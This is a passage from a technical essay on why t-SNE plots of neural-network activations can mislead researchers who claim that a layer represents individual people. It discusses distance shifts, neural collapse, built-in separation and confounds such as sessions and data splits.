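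Suppose any two visits in the streaming data have a squared distance of 1 if they are by the same customer and 9 if they are by different customers. The ordinary distances are 1 and 3, so every visit has a silhouette score of $(3-1)/3$, or about 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009. The plot stays the same, because the probabilities depend only on the difference of 8. But the ordinary distances are now 31.64 and 31.76, so the silhouette score falls to 0.004.

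We can treat each activation as the sum of a part shared by all of a customer's visits and a part specific to one visit, which reflects details such as the films on offer that day. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated visit-specific parts are nearly at right angles, so they add about the same amount to the squared distance between any two visits, whoever made them. The constant can be interpreted as this amount, which increases with the variation in the visit-specific parts. The table shows how much of the total variance comes from the customer under this interpretation.

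| Added constant | Squared distance, same customer | Squared distance, different customers | Silhouette score | Customer's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 88% |
| 16 | 17 | 25 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,009 | 0.004 | 0.8% |

A reader can't tell from a t-SNE plot which row applies. Someone who sees 20 well-separated clusters and writes in the caption that identity dominates the layer's activations could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

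The last row, however, is too extreme for a layer with 64 units. With 600 visits, adding exactly the same amount to every pair's squared distance can take up to 599 dimensions. If the private variation is random and spread evenly over 64 units, the amount it adds varies by about 18% from pair to pair. If it adds 1,000 on average, that variation is about 180, much larger than the difference of 8, and the islands would disappear. If it adds 16 on average, the variation is only about 3, so the islands would probably survive.

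t-SNE can exaggerate the separation between clusters more in wider layers. For Gaussian clusters with the same variance in every direction, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between centres that t-SNE needs to separate them grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. The typical distance from a point to its own centre grows faster, as the square root. In a language model's layer with thousands of units, identity could therefore account for a much smaller share of the variance than in a narrower layer and still produce separate clusters in the plot.

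t-SNE can show distinct clusters in data that are only weakly clustered, even when the data aren't contrived. For one figure, Arora and colleagues drew points from ten Gaussian clouds whose centres were only half a radius apart. PCA merged the clouds, while t-SNE separated them. By the paper's distance formula, the silhouette score of such data is only about 0.06, and cloud membership accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

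Even the squared distances of 1,001 and 1,009 meet the paper's definition of well-separated clusters. The distances between one customer's points are all equal, so $\gamma$ can be as small as 0.001, which makes 1,009 large enough. The definition compares the gap between clusters with how much the distances within a cluster vary, not with how large they are. The positive theorem and the exaggeration result are therefore compatible, because t-SNE can correctly detect clusters that are extremely weak by the silhouette score.

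### An impostor dataset and points that are nearly equidistant

Bergam and colleagues turn the property into a general theorem. For any dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the first one's, and t-SNE has exactly the same stationary layouts for both at every perplexity. A layout is stationary where the slope of the cost is zero, so gradient descent can stop there. They prove similar results for two other measures of cluster strength, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices.

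They also built such an impostor from real data, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers for each. They shrank all the squared distances between cells by the same large factor, added 1 to each, and calculated coordinates that produce the resulting distances. The t-SNE plots of the original and the impostor were practically indistinguishable, but a chart of the distances between cells showed that the clusters were much less separated in the impostor.

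Researchers often run PCA first, which discards some of the private variation, so the two t-SNE plots no longer match exactly. But in tests on 1,000 points from two 100-dimensional clouds, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different cluster strengths that gave similar plots.

Adding a large enough constant to all the squared distances in a dataset makes them nearly equal, relative to their size. So if t-SNE can produce a layout from some dataset of 600 points, it can also produce that layout from 600 points whose squared distances all lie within 1% of one another, or within any smaller margin. To demonstrate this, the researchers altered 200 equidistant points by at most 1% in different ways and obtained very different plots. Two networks could therefore have almost the same distances between activations and still yield completely different plots.

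Such small differences matter because t-SNE adjusts the width until about 30 of the 599 other points count as neighbours, even if they are only slightly closer than the rest. Li and Mossel instead analysed t-SNE with the width fixed in advance, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant. The layout that minimises t-SNE's objective puts nearly all of them in one tiny patch, so it doesn't suggest any groups.

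*On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) studies data that are symmetric about a centre, such as a single round cloud. It shows that, if two conjectures hold, the t-SNE objective has infinitely many different stationary layouts for these data. Some of these layouts contain spurious clusters. The result doesn't show how often t-SNE would end up in one, because a stationary layout can be unstable, meaning that a small change could move t-SNE away from it.

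### One added point that hides two clusters

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds. When they added a single point at the mean of all 400, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot still showed them.

In high dimensions, when private variation dominates, the squared distance from a point to the mean is only about half its squared distance to another point. The added point, which is at the mean, is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes a large share of each point's neighbour probability, which leaves less for the other points in that point's cluster, and the layout pulls both clusters towards the added point. In a talk, Bergam calls the added point a "hub" that glues the clusters together.

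The formal proof covers only a perplexity of 1, at which all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. It compares a dataset of equidistant points, which has a silhouette score of 0, with a dataset of two groups, which has a score of about 0.42. When each dataset's mean is added as an extra point, t-SNE has the same cost function for both, so no one could tell them apart from their plots. For ordinary perplexities the evidence is experimental, and the effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points. Adding a single point changed UMAP plots less, but adding several could still change their clusters considerably.

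The most relevant experiment for neural networks used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 specially placed points roughly halved the original articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot.

Something similar might happen by accident in a plot of streaming customers. Visits with almost no clicks give the network little information, so it might map them all close to the average activation. If the colours in a plot mix, a researcher could remove these visits and run t-SNE again before concluding that the layer doesn't separate people. The effect requires data that vary in a great many directions, so it is less of a risk in a 64-unit layer than in a large language model.

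### Outliers and unusual people

Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE limits how extreme an outlier can look, so a person who behaves like nobody else may not appear far from everyone else in the plot. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty band between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). This number has no upper limit in the original data, but it can't exceed about 3.27 in any stationary t-SNE layout of a large dataset. In practice, the researchers seldom saw a value above 0.2, and t-SNE sometimes placed the outlier among the other points.

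This happens because t-SNE calculates similarity differently in the data and in the plot. In the data, each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even if the point is an outlier. Similarity in the plot depends on the actual distance between points, so an outlier placed far from all the others would have too little similarity to them. t-SNE can match the data's probabilities only by moving the outlier closer to some other points.

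Bergam and colleagues tested this on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. By their measure, all 50 were outliers relative to the ordinary records. PCA kept most of them apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP also hides outliers and tends to put them deeper inside the clusters.

Jeon and colleagues, in contrast, list outlier identification among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an outlier. A plot that preserves neighbours might help to find a visit that falls between groups or outside them all. It can't show how far a visit is from the others, and the fraud example suggests that it may not reveal a distant one. For extreme cases, the theorem and the experiment are more direct evidence than a general classification of tasks. A researcher looking for unusual people should therefore calculate distances in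 the activations.

How much this affects a plot of people depends on the number of points per person. If an unusual streaming customer has 30 visits that resemble one another, the visits are each other's nearest neighbours and should still form an island. That island will look much like the other 19, however different the customer is. If the customer has only one visit, the algorithm has to treat some other people's visits as its neighbours, and a reader could easily mistake it for an ordinary visit by one of them. In plots with one dot per person, such as those from BLUE and PersonaAgent, any dot could be misread this way.

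### Clusters that t-SNE fails to show

Hubs are a somewhat artificial cause of false negatives, but Yang and colleagues also found false negatives in five existing datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points, from areas such as engine tests, forest radar and simulated particle collisions. For each dataset, they sorted the rows and columns of the matrix of neighbour similarities by cluster. High similarities were concentrated in blocks along the diagonal, so the clusters were present in the information that t-SNE is designed to reproduce. The plots nevertheless showed no major clusters. Three looked like a diamond of many small groups, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

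The researchers tried to make the clusters visible in the three smallest cases by varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 and changing the shape of the Student-t curve, but neither worked. They then tried two other optimization algorithms, one of which sets the learning rate automatically, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be the explanation. These usually reached a lower loss but didn't reveal the clusters. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. This suggests that t-SNE missed the clusters because of its loss function rather than poor optimization.

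These datasets have large clusters, many with thousands of points, so t-SNE can break them into fragments when it uses neighbourhoods of a few dozen points. The streaming data are less vulnerable to this, with 30 visits per customer. The handwriting data are much more like the failed cases, with an average of about 33,000 time steps per writer. If the writers mixed in a plot of those activations, that would be weak evidence that the layer doesn't separate them.

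*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes two measures that help show at which stage expected clusters were lost. Both use the neighbour links that t-SNE or UMAP computes before it places any points. In the streaming data, precision is the share of a visit's link strength that goes to visits by the same customer, and recall is the share of that customer's other visits that the visit is linked to. If both are high and the colours still mix, the layout has lost the clusters. If precision is low, the clusters were already missing from the links, either because the activations don't contain them or because the perplexity is unsuitable.

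Some loss is unavoidable with any method. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treat the data as a network of links between neighbours. A layout preserves the network if, for some distance $r$, all neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all non-neighbours are at least $\alpha r$ apart. If $\alpha$ is below 1, some non-neighbours can be closer together than some neighbours. The authors prove that even then, for almost all networks of $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $\log n$, so two dimensions are too few when $n$ is large enough.

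This result's general lower bound doesn't rule out a flat plot of 600 points, because for $\alpha = 1$ it is little more than one dimension. A stricter bound for ordinary Euclidean space is about 40 dimensions, but it applies to typical networks among all possible ones, in which about half of all pairs are neighbours. If each customer's visits were all neighbours of one another and of no other visits, a straight line could preserve the network, with one spot for each customer. Two dimensions can't generally preserve a more complicated pattern, in which visits also have neighbours among other people's visits. Snoeck and colleagues make a similar distinction when they reconcile their result with Arora and colleagues' theorem, which concerns whole clusters rather than each point's neighbours.

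### Why the order of neighbours matters

The impostor datasets are limited as a criticism of t-SNE, because adding a constant to every squared distance changes the distances but not their order. A visit whose 29 nearest neighbours all belonged to the same customer before the shift has the same 29 neighbours afterwards. The impostor's clusters are weak by the silhouette score, but a classifier that identifies the customer from the nearest activations would be exactly as accurate on the impostor as on the original.

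The result for nearly equidistant points also seems less of a problem once the plot is coloured by customer. To produce a chosen layout, Bergam and colleagues have to choose the tiny differences between distances to match it. Random differences would hardly ever group the visits by customer, so islands that match the names are still good evidence that visits by the same customer tend to be closest to one another, though not of how much closer they are.

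Ignoring a constant can help when noise makes all distances look alike, as Lause and colleagues argued for cell data. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this. They plotted samples from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions rose, but the t-SNE plots changed little and still showed the two real clusters. Verma, one of the three authors, still describes t-SNE as remarkably effective at visualizing clusters in the talk *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, and warns in the same list that it can show clusters where none exist.

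Whether the private variation is noise depends on the question. It can reasonably be disregarded, as t-SNE does, if the question is whether a layer contains enough information to recognise a customer. But the films on offer during a visit are relevant to a network's prediction of the next click. If most of the layer's variance comes from those films and 1% comes from the customer, the claim that the network mainly represents individuals is false, but the plot would still show 20 islands, as clean as if the claim were true.

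## Whether the clusters come from learning

Even if the 20 islands correspond to real groups in the activations, and each group belongs to one customer, the network might have discovered nothing about people. There are four other possible explanations, and each needs its own control: the customers may already be separate in the click records, the researchers may have trained the network to identify them, the model's design may keep them apart, or the colours may come from the same numbers as the positions.

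### People who already differ in the raw data

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations can still cluster by person, because networks tend to give similar activations to similar inputs. Suppose a researcher summarises each click record as a list of numbers, and the squared distance between two records is 1 for the same customer and 9 for different customers. A linear layer of 64 units with suitably scaled random weights multiplies each squared distance by a factor that averages 1 and typically varies by about 18%. Records from different customers stay much farther apart than records from the same customer, so a t-SNE plot of this untrained layer would show 20 clearly separated clusters.

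A researcher can check whether the clusters come from learning by looking for the same clusters in the raw click records, or by passing the records through an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The second comparison is usually fairer for networks that process sequences, because an untrained copy also combines information over time, while each input in the fruit-fly plots covers a single instant. Any remaining difference between the trained and untrained networks must come from training. Untrained networks vary, so the researcher should try several.

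As with comparisons between layers, counting same-customer neighbours is safer than comparing plots. These invented results give the share of each visit's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same customer:

| Click records | Untrained network | Trained network | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | The customers were already separate |
| 30% | 85% | 87% | The architecture separates them without training |
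| 30% | 35% | 90% | Training made identity prominent |
| 90% | 88% | 40% | Training made identity less prominent |

Raw data can be enough to produce clusters of individuals. Van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE plot of faces separated individuals using pixel values alone. Location data may be an even clearer case. *Encoding Agent Trajectories as Representations with Sequence Transformers* (Tsiligkaridis, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) presents STARE, a network that represents a day as a list of the places where someone stopped and the time spent at each. In the paper's simulations, every agent had one home and one workplace, and agents in the same group lived near one another or shared an office.

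The input to STARE includes a code for the map square that contains the agent's home. If nobody else lives in that square, a lookup table could identify the agent from that code alone, without a neural network. An untrained copy of STARE would probably also give one agent's days similar activations, because those days contain many of the same codes. The t-SNE plot in the paper shows only the trained network, so it can't show how much training contributed to the clusters.

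The researchers also applied STARE to GPS records of 49 ravens. They found four groups in separate areas and described telling the groups apart as trivial. Telling apart ravens within a group was much harder. This suggests that much of the visible structure came from where the birds lived.

### Networks trained to name the person

Another limitation of STARE's plot is that clusters by agent are the expected result of the network's training. The researchers trained the version in the plot to name the agent from a day's record, which rewards the network for separating the agents. They then ran t-SNE on its activations for 37 simulated agents and found many distinct clusters. Agents whose days the network confused, such as 1 and 3, lay close together.

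*JAXAHT* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for research on agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, uses a similar plot to argue that a set of artificial teammates behave differently from one another. Its authors paired each teammate with a partner trained to play well with it. They trained a classifier to identify the pair from both players' observations and actions, and ran t-SNE on the classifier's activations. In a cooperative cooking game, the pairs occupied largely separate regions, which the paper describes as "confirming" that the teammates' behaviour is diverse.

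The classifier could have separated the pairs by the partners' behaviour alone. Two identical teammates might have partners that learned different habits, and their games would then look different. One way to check this is to give every teammate the same partner.

They also ran a test that doesn't need the plot, in which every teammate played with every partner. Teams generally scored higher when the partner had trained with that teammate. This suggests that many teammates require different strategies, although some partners also did well with other teammates. They note that a low score might instead mean that a partner can't cope with small changes in behaviour. A version of the plot with a common partner would help rule that out.

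### Why training on names produces clusters

Classifiers tend to form tight clusters by class if training continues for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers of three types on seven datasets. They kept training after the networks had classified nearly all the training images correctly, and they tracked the activations of the last layer before the classification step. They called the resulting pattern neural collapse:

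- The activations of each class converge on the class average.
- The class averages become equally far from the overall average and from each other.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class averages.
- The network chooses the class whose average is nearest.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. With 20 customers, the cosine approaches $-1/19$, which is an angle of about 93 degrees. Each customer's 30 visits would then be at almost the same point, and every visit would have a silhouette score close to 1.

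*Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which extends this research to language models, lists three conditions for complete collapse. The number of classes can exceed the layer's dimensions by at most one, so a 64-unit layer can collapse completely for no more than 65 customers. Each class needs the same number of examples, and very similar activations must not have different labels. Partial collapse is more common. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the pattern develops gradually and begins before the network classifies all the training data correctly. A t-SNE plot could therefore show clearly separated clusters long before collapse is complete.

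A simplified model helps to explain why this happens. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, let training choose each activation directly instead of computing it from an input. Neural collapse still appeared. In a common version of this model, the loss for one visit by customer $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(Wh + b,\; y_c) + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation for the visit, $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the classifier, $y_c$ is the correct name, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets a small penalty on large activations. For given $W$ and $b$, this function has a single lowest point. The formula contains the customer's name but nothing about the visit, so the lowest point is the same for all 30 of that customer's visits, and training moves all 30 activations towards it.

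The same argument applies to false names. If the researcher assigned 20 invented names to the 600 visits at random, the visits that shared an invented name would also share a lowest point. A real network must compute its activations from the visits, so it can reach these points only if it is flexible enough to memorise which visit has which name, as large networks often are. Image classifiers can reach almost zero error on training images with random labels, while doing no better than chance on new images. A large network trained on the invented names could therefore produce 20 islands that don't correspond to anything about the customers.

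Complete collapse would also remove information about which customers are alike, because all the class averages would be equally far apart. Similar agents are close together in STARE's plot, which suggests either that its network was some way from complete collapse or that the plot includes days outside the training set.

When the training target is something other than identity, collapse doesn't favour clusters by person. A network that predicts the next film tends to group visits by the film that comes next. Clusters by customer would be more surprising, as clusters by writer were in the handwriting network, which was trained without writers' names. The *DTAMLP* paper coloured its plot by the next item in the session, which is the grouping that training was most likely to separate.

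### What clusters of new sequences show

A plot can still be useful when the network was trained on names. A network that has only memorised its training visits can't place new visits with the right customer more often than chance, so a network that reliably beats chance has learned something about the customers that also holds outside the training data.

STARE passes this test. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues kept 15% of the data for testing, and the network's accuracy was far above chance:

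| Data | Individuals | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small simulation | 37 | 94.2% | 2.7% |
| Medium simulation | 348 | 78.6% | 0.3% |
| Large simulation | 1,288 | 73.1% | 0.08% |
| Very large simulation | 10,909 | 51.7% | 0.009% |
| Ravens | 49 | 39.5% | 2.0% |

The chance column assumes that everyone has the same number of days. Compared with the plot, these results are better evidence that the network learned to recognise individuals, though days from the same period can be alike for reasons other than the person's habits. Recognition may also require little knowledge of an agent's behaviour, since a network that had learned only each agent's address would do well here.

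For the same reason, a t-SNE plot of an identity-trained network should show only new sequences. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues don't specify which days their plot covers. *JAXAHT* reports collecting separate games for testing, 20 per pair for the cooking game, but its description of the plot doesn't specify which games are shown.

Clusters in the training data are a poor guide to how new data will look. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images tended to improve as collapse progressed. Mixon and colleagues argue that collapse helps a classifier with new data if the underlying features also work for that data. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of new images did not collapse in a standard image classifier. In several of the paper's experiments, networks with more collapse on the training data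 did worse on new data, including when researchers reused their features for a different task.

Researchers can measure the difference without a plot. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, gives this formula for the amount of variation that remains within classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ measures the spread of activations around their class averages, and $\Sigma_B$ measures the spread of the class averages. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. The result is zero under complete collapse. If it is close to zero for the training visits but much larger for new visits, most of the tightness in a plot of training visits comes from memorisation.

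A harder test is to train the network to name 20 customers, stop training, and then give it visits from 20 others. If those visits also cluster by customer, and better than in an untrained copy of the network, the network has learned a general way of distinguishing people. This would support the usual caption much more strongly than clusters of the customers it learned to name.

### Separation built into the model

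Some models give each person separate parameters, which can keep people apart regardless of their data. Tsfasman, Philippsen and colleagues (2022), in *The world seems different in a social context*, used such a model to study how people judge lengths. In an earlier experiment, 25 participants saw two points and reproduced the distance between them. They did this alone, with a robot that behaved mechanically, and with one that behaved socially.

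The researchers trained recurrent networks with 25 units to reproduce the participants' answers. They gave each participant a separate initial state for each condition, 75 states in all. An initial state is the network's activation before it receives any input. During training, the researchers specified which state belonged to each answer. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions and also pushed the variance of the initial states towards a target. The researchers set this target to 10 million to make sure that the participants and conditions were "sufficiently separated".

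If someone coloured this network's activations by participant, separate clusters would be weak evidence that it had learned individual differences, because participants' activations already differ at the first time step, when the input is the same for everyone. Tsfasman and colleagues explain this design and don't claim that the network discovered individual differences on the basis of such clusters. They coloured their PCA plots by condition and measured how much participants differed within each condition at the start and end of a trial.

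The positions of the initial states could still be informative, because training adjusts them to fit the answers. The split-half test that would suit Das and colleagues' memory vectors would also work here, with a separate initial state for each half of a participant's trials in one condition. Another test would be to lower the target variance and check whether the participants remain separate.

A similar concern arises when researchers set the number of groups in advance. *Causal Disentanglement for Semantics-Aware Intent Learning in Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CaDSI, a recommender that divides each user's representation into a chosen number of parts, which the researchers interpret as different intents. They chose four parts, ran t-SNE on the representations of 100 readers from a book-review site, and saw four clusters. They note that the numbers match and take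 the plot as a sign that CaDSI groups users with the same intent.

The setting doesn't guarantee four clusters, because every user has all four parts. The match could be a coincidence, or each user's representation could be dominated by one part. One test would be to train a model with eight parts. If the plot then showed eight clusters, the setting would be producing them, but if it still showed four, they would more likely reflect the readers. The researchers trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts but compared only recommendation quality. On the book data, quality was lower with four parts than with two, so there is little independent reason to think that these readers have four kinds of intent.

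As in BLUE's plot, each dot is one person, so even four genuine clusters would show only groups of similar readers.

### Colours that come from the same numbers

Agreement between clusters and colours is good evidence only if the colours come from an independent source. Suppose the researcher has no names and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the 600 activations into 20 groups, then runs t-SNE on the same activations and colours the points by group. K-means always returns the number of groups requested, even if the data form one round cloud. Each group would take up its own region of that cloud, and t-SNE tends to keep neighbours together, so the plot would still show 20 coloured patches.

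Shuffling the colours wouldn't expose this error. The real k-means groups would fit the layout far better than shuffled ones, because the groups and the layout come from the same distances.

The circularity is less obvious when the colours come from a related set of numbers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PROPER*, describe a way to personalise a language model by first adapting it to groups of users. The model has several sets of additional weights, called experts. A component called a router decides how much each expert contributes, using both the current text $x$ and a trainable vector $u$ for the user:

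$$\omega = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(xM_g) + \operatorname{softmax}(uM_u)\big)$$

The matrices $M_g$ and $M_u$ are also trainable. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The researchers averaged each user's expert weights $\omega$ and clustered the users into five groups by these averages. They then ran t-SNE on the user vectors $u$ and coloured the points by group. The colours matched the layout, and the researchers describe this as a clear correlation between the vectors and the expert weights.

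Some correlation is unavoidable because the model computes $\omega$ partly from $u$. Two users with nearly the same vector will get nearly the same expert weights for the same text. The plot confirms that the router responds to the user vectors, but it isn't independent evidence that the groups reflect real preferences.

The groups are also partly built in. Training includes a penalty that grows when different users' expert weights overlap:

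$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i \neq j} \left| \omega_{u_i}^{\top} \omega_{u_j} \right|$$

The distribution of expert weights had five distinct peaks with this penalty and the user-aware router, but the weights overlapped heavily with an ordinary router and no penalty. The researchers present this as a success for their design, and it may be one, but the difference also suggests that the design produced much of the separation.

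Their accuracy results are more useful. On a film-tagging task, the group stage reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 68.6% without the penalty and 65.9% with an ordinary router, so information about the user evidently helps the model. To test whether the groups describe real people, the researchers could colour the user vectors by something the model never received, such as each user's favourite genre in a later year.

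### Which control answers which explanation

An untrained copy of the network is a good control for differences in the raw data, but it doesn't rule out the other problems. In PROPER, for example, the user vectors start as random numbers, so an untrained model would show no meaningful groups. The trained model would look better by comparison even if the penalty had created all the separation.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that favours learning |
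|---|---|---|
| The raw data already differ by person | Raw inputs and an untrained copy of the network | Same-person neighbours are clearly more common after training |
| The network memorised the names | New sequences, then new people | New sequences still group by person |
| The design keeps people apart | Separate parameters for two halves of one person's data | The two halves end up close together |
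| A preset number determines the groups | Several values of that number | The number of clusters stays the same |
| The colours come from the activations | Labels from an independent source | The clusters match those labels too |

The handwriting study avoids most of these problems, since its network had no separate parameters for each writer and the colours came from records of who wrote each document. It lacks the first control, a plot of an untrained copy of the network, which would show how much of the separation between writers was present before training.

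## Whether the clusters follow the person or something else

Training may have produced the 20 islands without teaching the network anything about the 20 customers themselves. The layer might instead encode a confound, something that varies along with the person, such as the device. Each of the common confounds needs different data to rule it out:

| Confound | How it could produce clusters by person | Data that would separate the two |
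|---|---|---|
| Session | Each person has a single recording | Several sessions per person |
| Device | Each person uses their own phone or headset | People who switch or share devices |
| Task | Each person does a different task | Everyone does the same tasks |
| Partner | Each agent always plays with the same teammate | Every agent plays with every partner |
| Topic | One user talks about books, another about films | Several users on each topic |
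| Sequence length | Some people make longer visits | Sequences cut to the same length |
| Activity level | Some people have much longer histories | People with equally long histories |

Some of these are partly traits of the person. A customer who always makes long visits differs from the others, perhaps for years. But a layer that encodes only visit length can't distinguish two customers who share that habit.

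### One session per person

The session is the hardest confound to rule out, because it includes everything particular to one occasion, from the person's mood to the position of a sensor. Write the activation for piece $r$ of person $p$'s session $s$ as

$$x_{psr} = \mu + a_p + b_{ps} + e_{psr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the part that stays with the person, $b_{ps}$ is the part particular to that session, and $e_{psr}$ is everything else. If each person has only one session, adding any amount to $a_p$ and subtracting it from $b_{ps}$ leaves every activation unchanged, so no plot can separate the two, even with more people. The handwriting study has this problem because it has only one document per writer. With two sessions per person, subtracting one session's average from the other's removes $a_p$ and shows how much the sessions differ.

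Researchers who try to identify people from their heartbeat or brain activity know this problem. According to *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026), most studies of heartbeat identification use a single session and report excellent results, which may partly reflect electrode placement, posture or the person's state at the time. Studies that test on a different session consistently report lower performance. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) therefore uses each person's first session as the reference and later ones as the test, with 1,699 sessions from 100 people. *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy* (2026) uses three increasingly difficult tests, comparing separate recordings of the same stimulus, then different stimuli within one recording protocol, then different stimuli across two protocols.

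In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) measured how well people can still be recognized after such changes. They cut EEG recordings, which capture electrical activity at the scalp, into 2-second segments, calculated signal strength in five frequency bands, and trained classifiers to identify the person. These band strengths are measured directly rather than taken from a network's activations, but the same confounds apply.

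| Training data | Test data | People | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 1 | 15 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| Day 1 | Day 200 | 15 | 75.0% | 6.7% |
| Random segments | Remaining segments | 103 | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Rest | Movement tasks | 103 | 50.4% | 1.0% |
| Random segments | Remaining segments | 39 | 69.9% | 2.6% |
| Imagining a genuine signature | Imagining a forged one | 39 | 1.6% | 2.6% |

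Much of what identified the 15 people on the first day remained 199 days later, but a plot of the first day alone would have overstated how much lasted. The change of task in the second dataset reduced recognition even more. In the third dataset, recognition fell below chance, but this result is provisional because the headset had only five electrodes and an export error in the published data had merged 70 people's identification numbers into 39.

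In the 15-person dataset, the average distance between one person's sessions was 10.0, and the average distance between different people in the same session was 20.5. A researcher can make the same comparison with a network's activations to test directly whether they differ more between people than between sessions.

Ugail and colleagues also estimate that the person accounts for 70.2% of the variance in this dataset and the session for only 2.4%. In their model, the session effect is the same for everybody, so variance from a headset that sat differently on one person on one day counts towards the remaining 27.4% rather than the session's 2.4%. This may be why accuracy can fall by 24 percentage points although the estimated session effect is small.

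### Windows cut from one recording

Researchers who have one long recording per person often cut it into overlapping windows to get more points. Such windows form clusters even if people don't differ at all. Suppose the records of 20 people are pure noise. Each window covers 50 time steps, the next one starts 5 steps later, and a layer's 64 activations are simple averages over the window. If two windows share a fraction $f$ of their steps, their expected squared distance is

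$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = (1 - f)\,D$$

where $D$ is the expected squared distance between windows with no steps in common. Consecutive windows share 90% of their steps, so their squared distance is about a tenth of $D$. Windows from different people share nothing, and with 64 activations their squared distances vary by only about 18% around $D$. A window's closest neighbours are therefore almost always from the same recording, and a t-SNE plot would show islands or strands that match the names perfectly.

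As with the k-means groups, shuffling the names among the windows wouldn't expose the error. The shuffle has to move whole recordings.

Windows that don't overlap share no steps, but they can still come from the same session. The EEG segments didn't overlap, yet accuracy still depended heavily on whether the test segments came from the same day as the training segments.

### Splitting by record, by person or by session

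Researchers often support a plot with a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but confounds can inflate that accuracy too. If they assign records to the training and test sets at random, nearly everyone has records in both. The classifier can then use patterns specific to a person to predict the label it learned from that person's training records.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain this with an invented example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier has to diagnose the disease from walking speed. It is right about half the time when tested only on people it wasn't trained on. If it was trained on other records from the same four people, it is always right, because each speed belongs to one person.

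They then measured the effect on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. With records split at random, the classifier misidentified the activity about 2% of the time, even when the data came from only two people. With the data split by person, the error was 27% for two people and 7% to 9% for 30. They also reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or phones for clinical predictions, and found that 28 had split by record. Among the papers that reported usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for splits by record and 13% for splits by person.

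In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) tested for this problem by shuffling the diagnoses among people while giving all of one person's recordings the same label. A classifier can't learn about the disease from such labels, but it can still memorise which label goes with which voice. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient's recording above a healthy person's, so guessing gives 0.5. For voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's, the shuffled labels gave an AUC of around 0.95. The real labels gave no higher AUC, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. With data from a finger-tapping task, the real labels gave a higher AUC than the shuffled ones.

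The shuffled scores fell as the number of people rose to 42 and then 240. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say this is because more people are harder to tell apart, but the larger groups could also include people with far fewer recordings.

Brain recordings have the same weakness. For 63 people with or without depression, Ugail and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.9996 when they split the data by segment and 0.939 when they split it by person. They also trained a classifier only to identify the person, then looked up that person's diagnosis, and got a perfect score. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier trained on a split by record identified participants from their movements without error.

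These results weaken the case for diagnosis, and although they seem to support the claim that behaviour identifies people, they don't establish it. The classifier might have recognised something other than the person. For example, participants recorded their voices on smartphones, so the classifier could have relied partly on the microphone.

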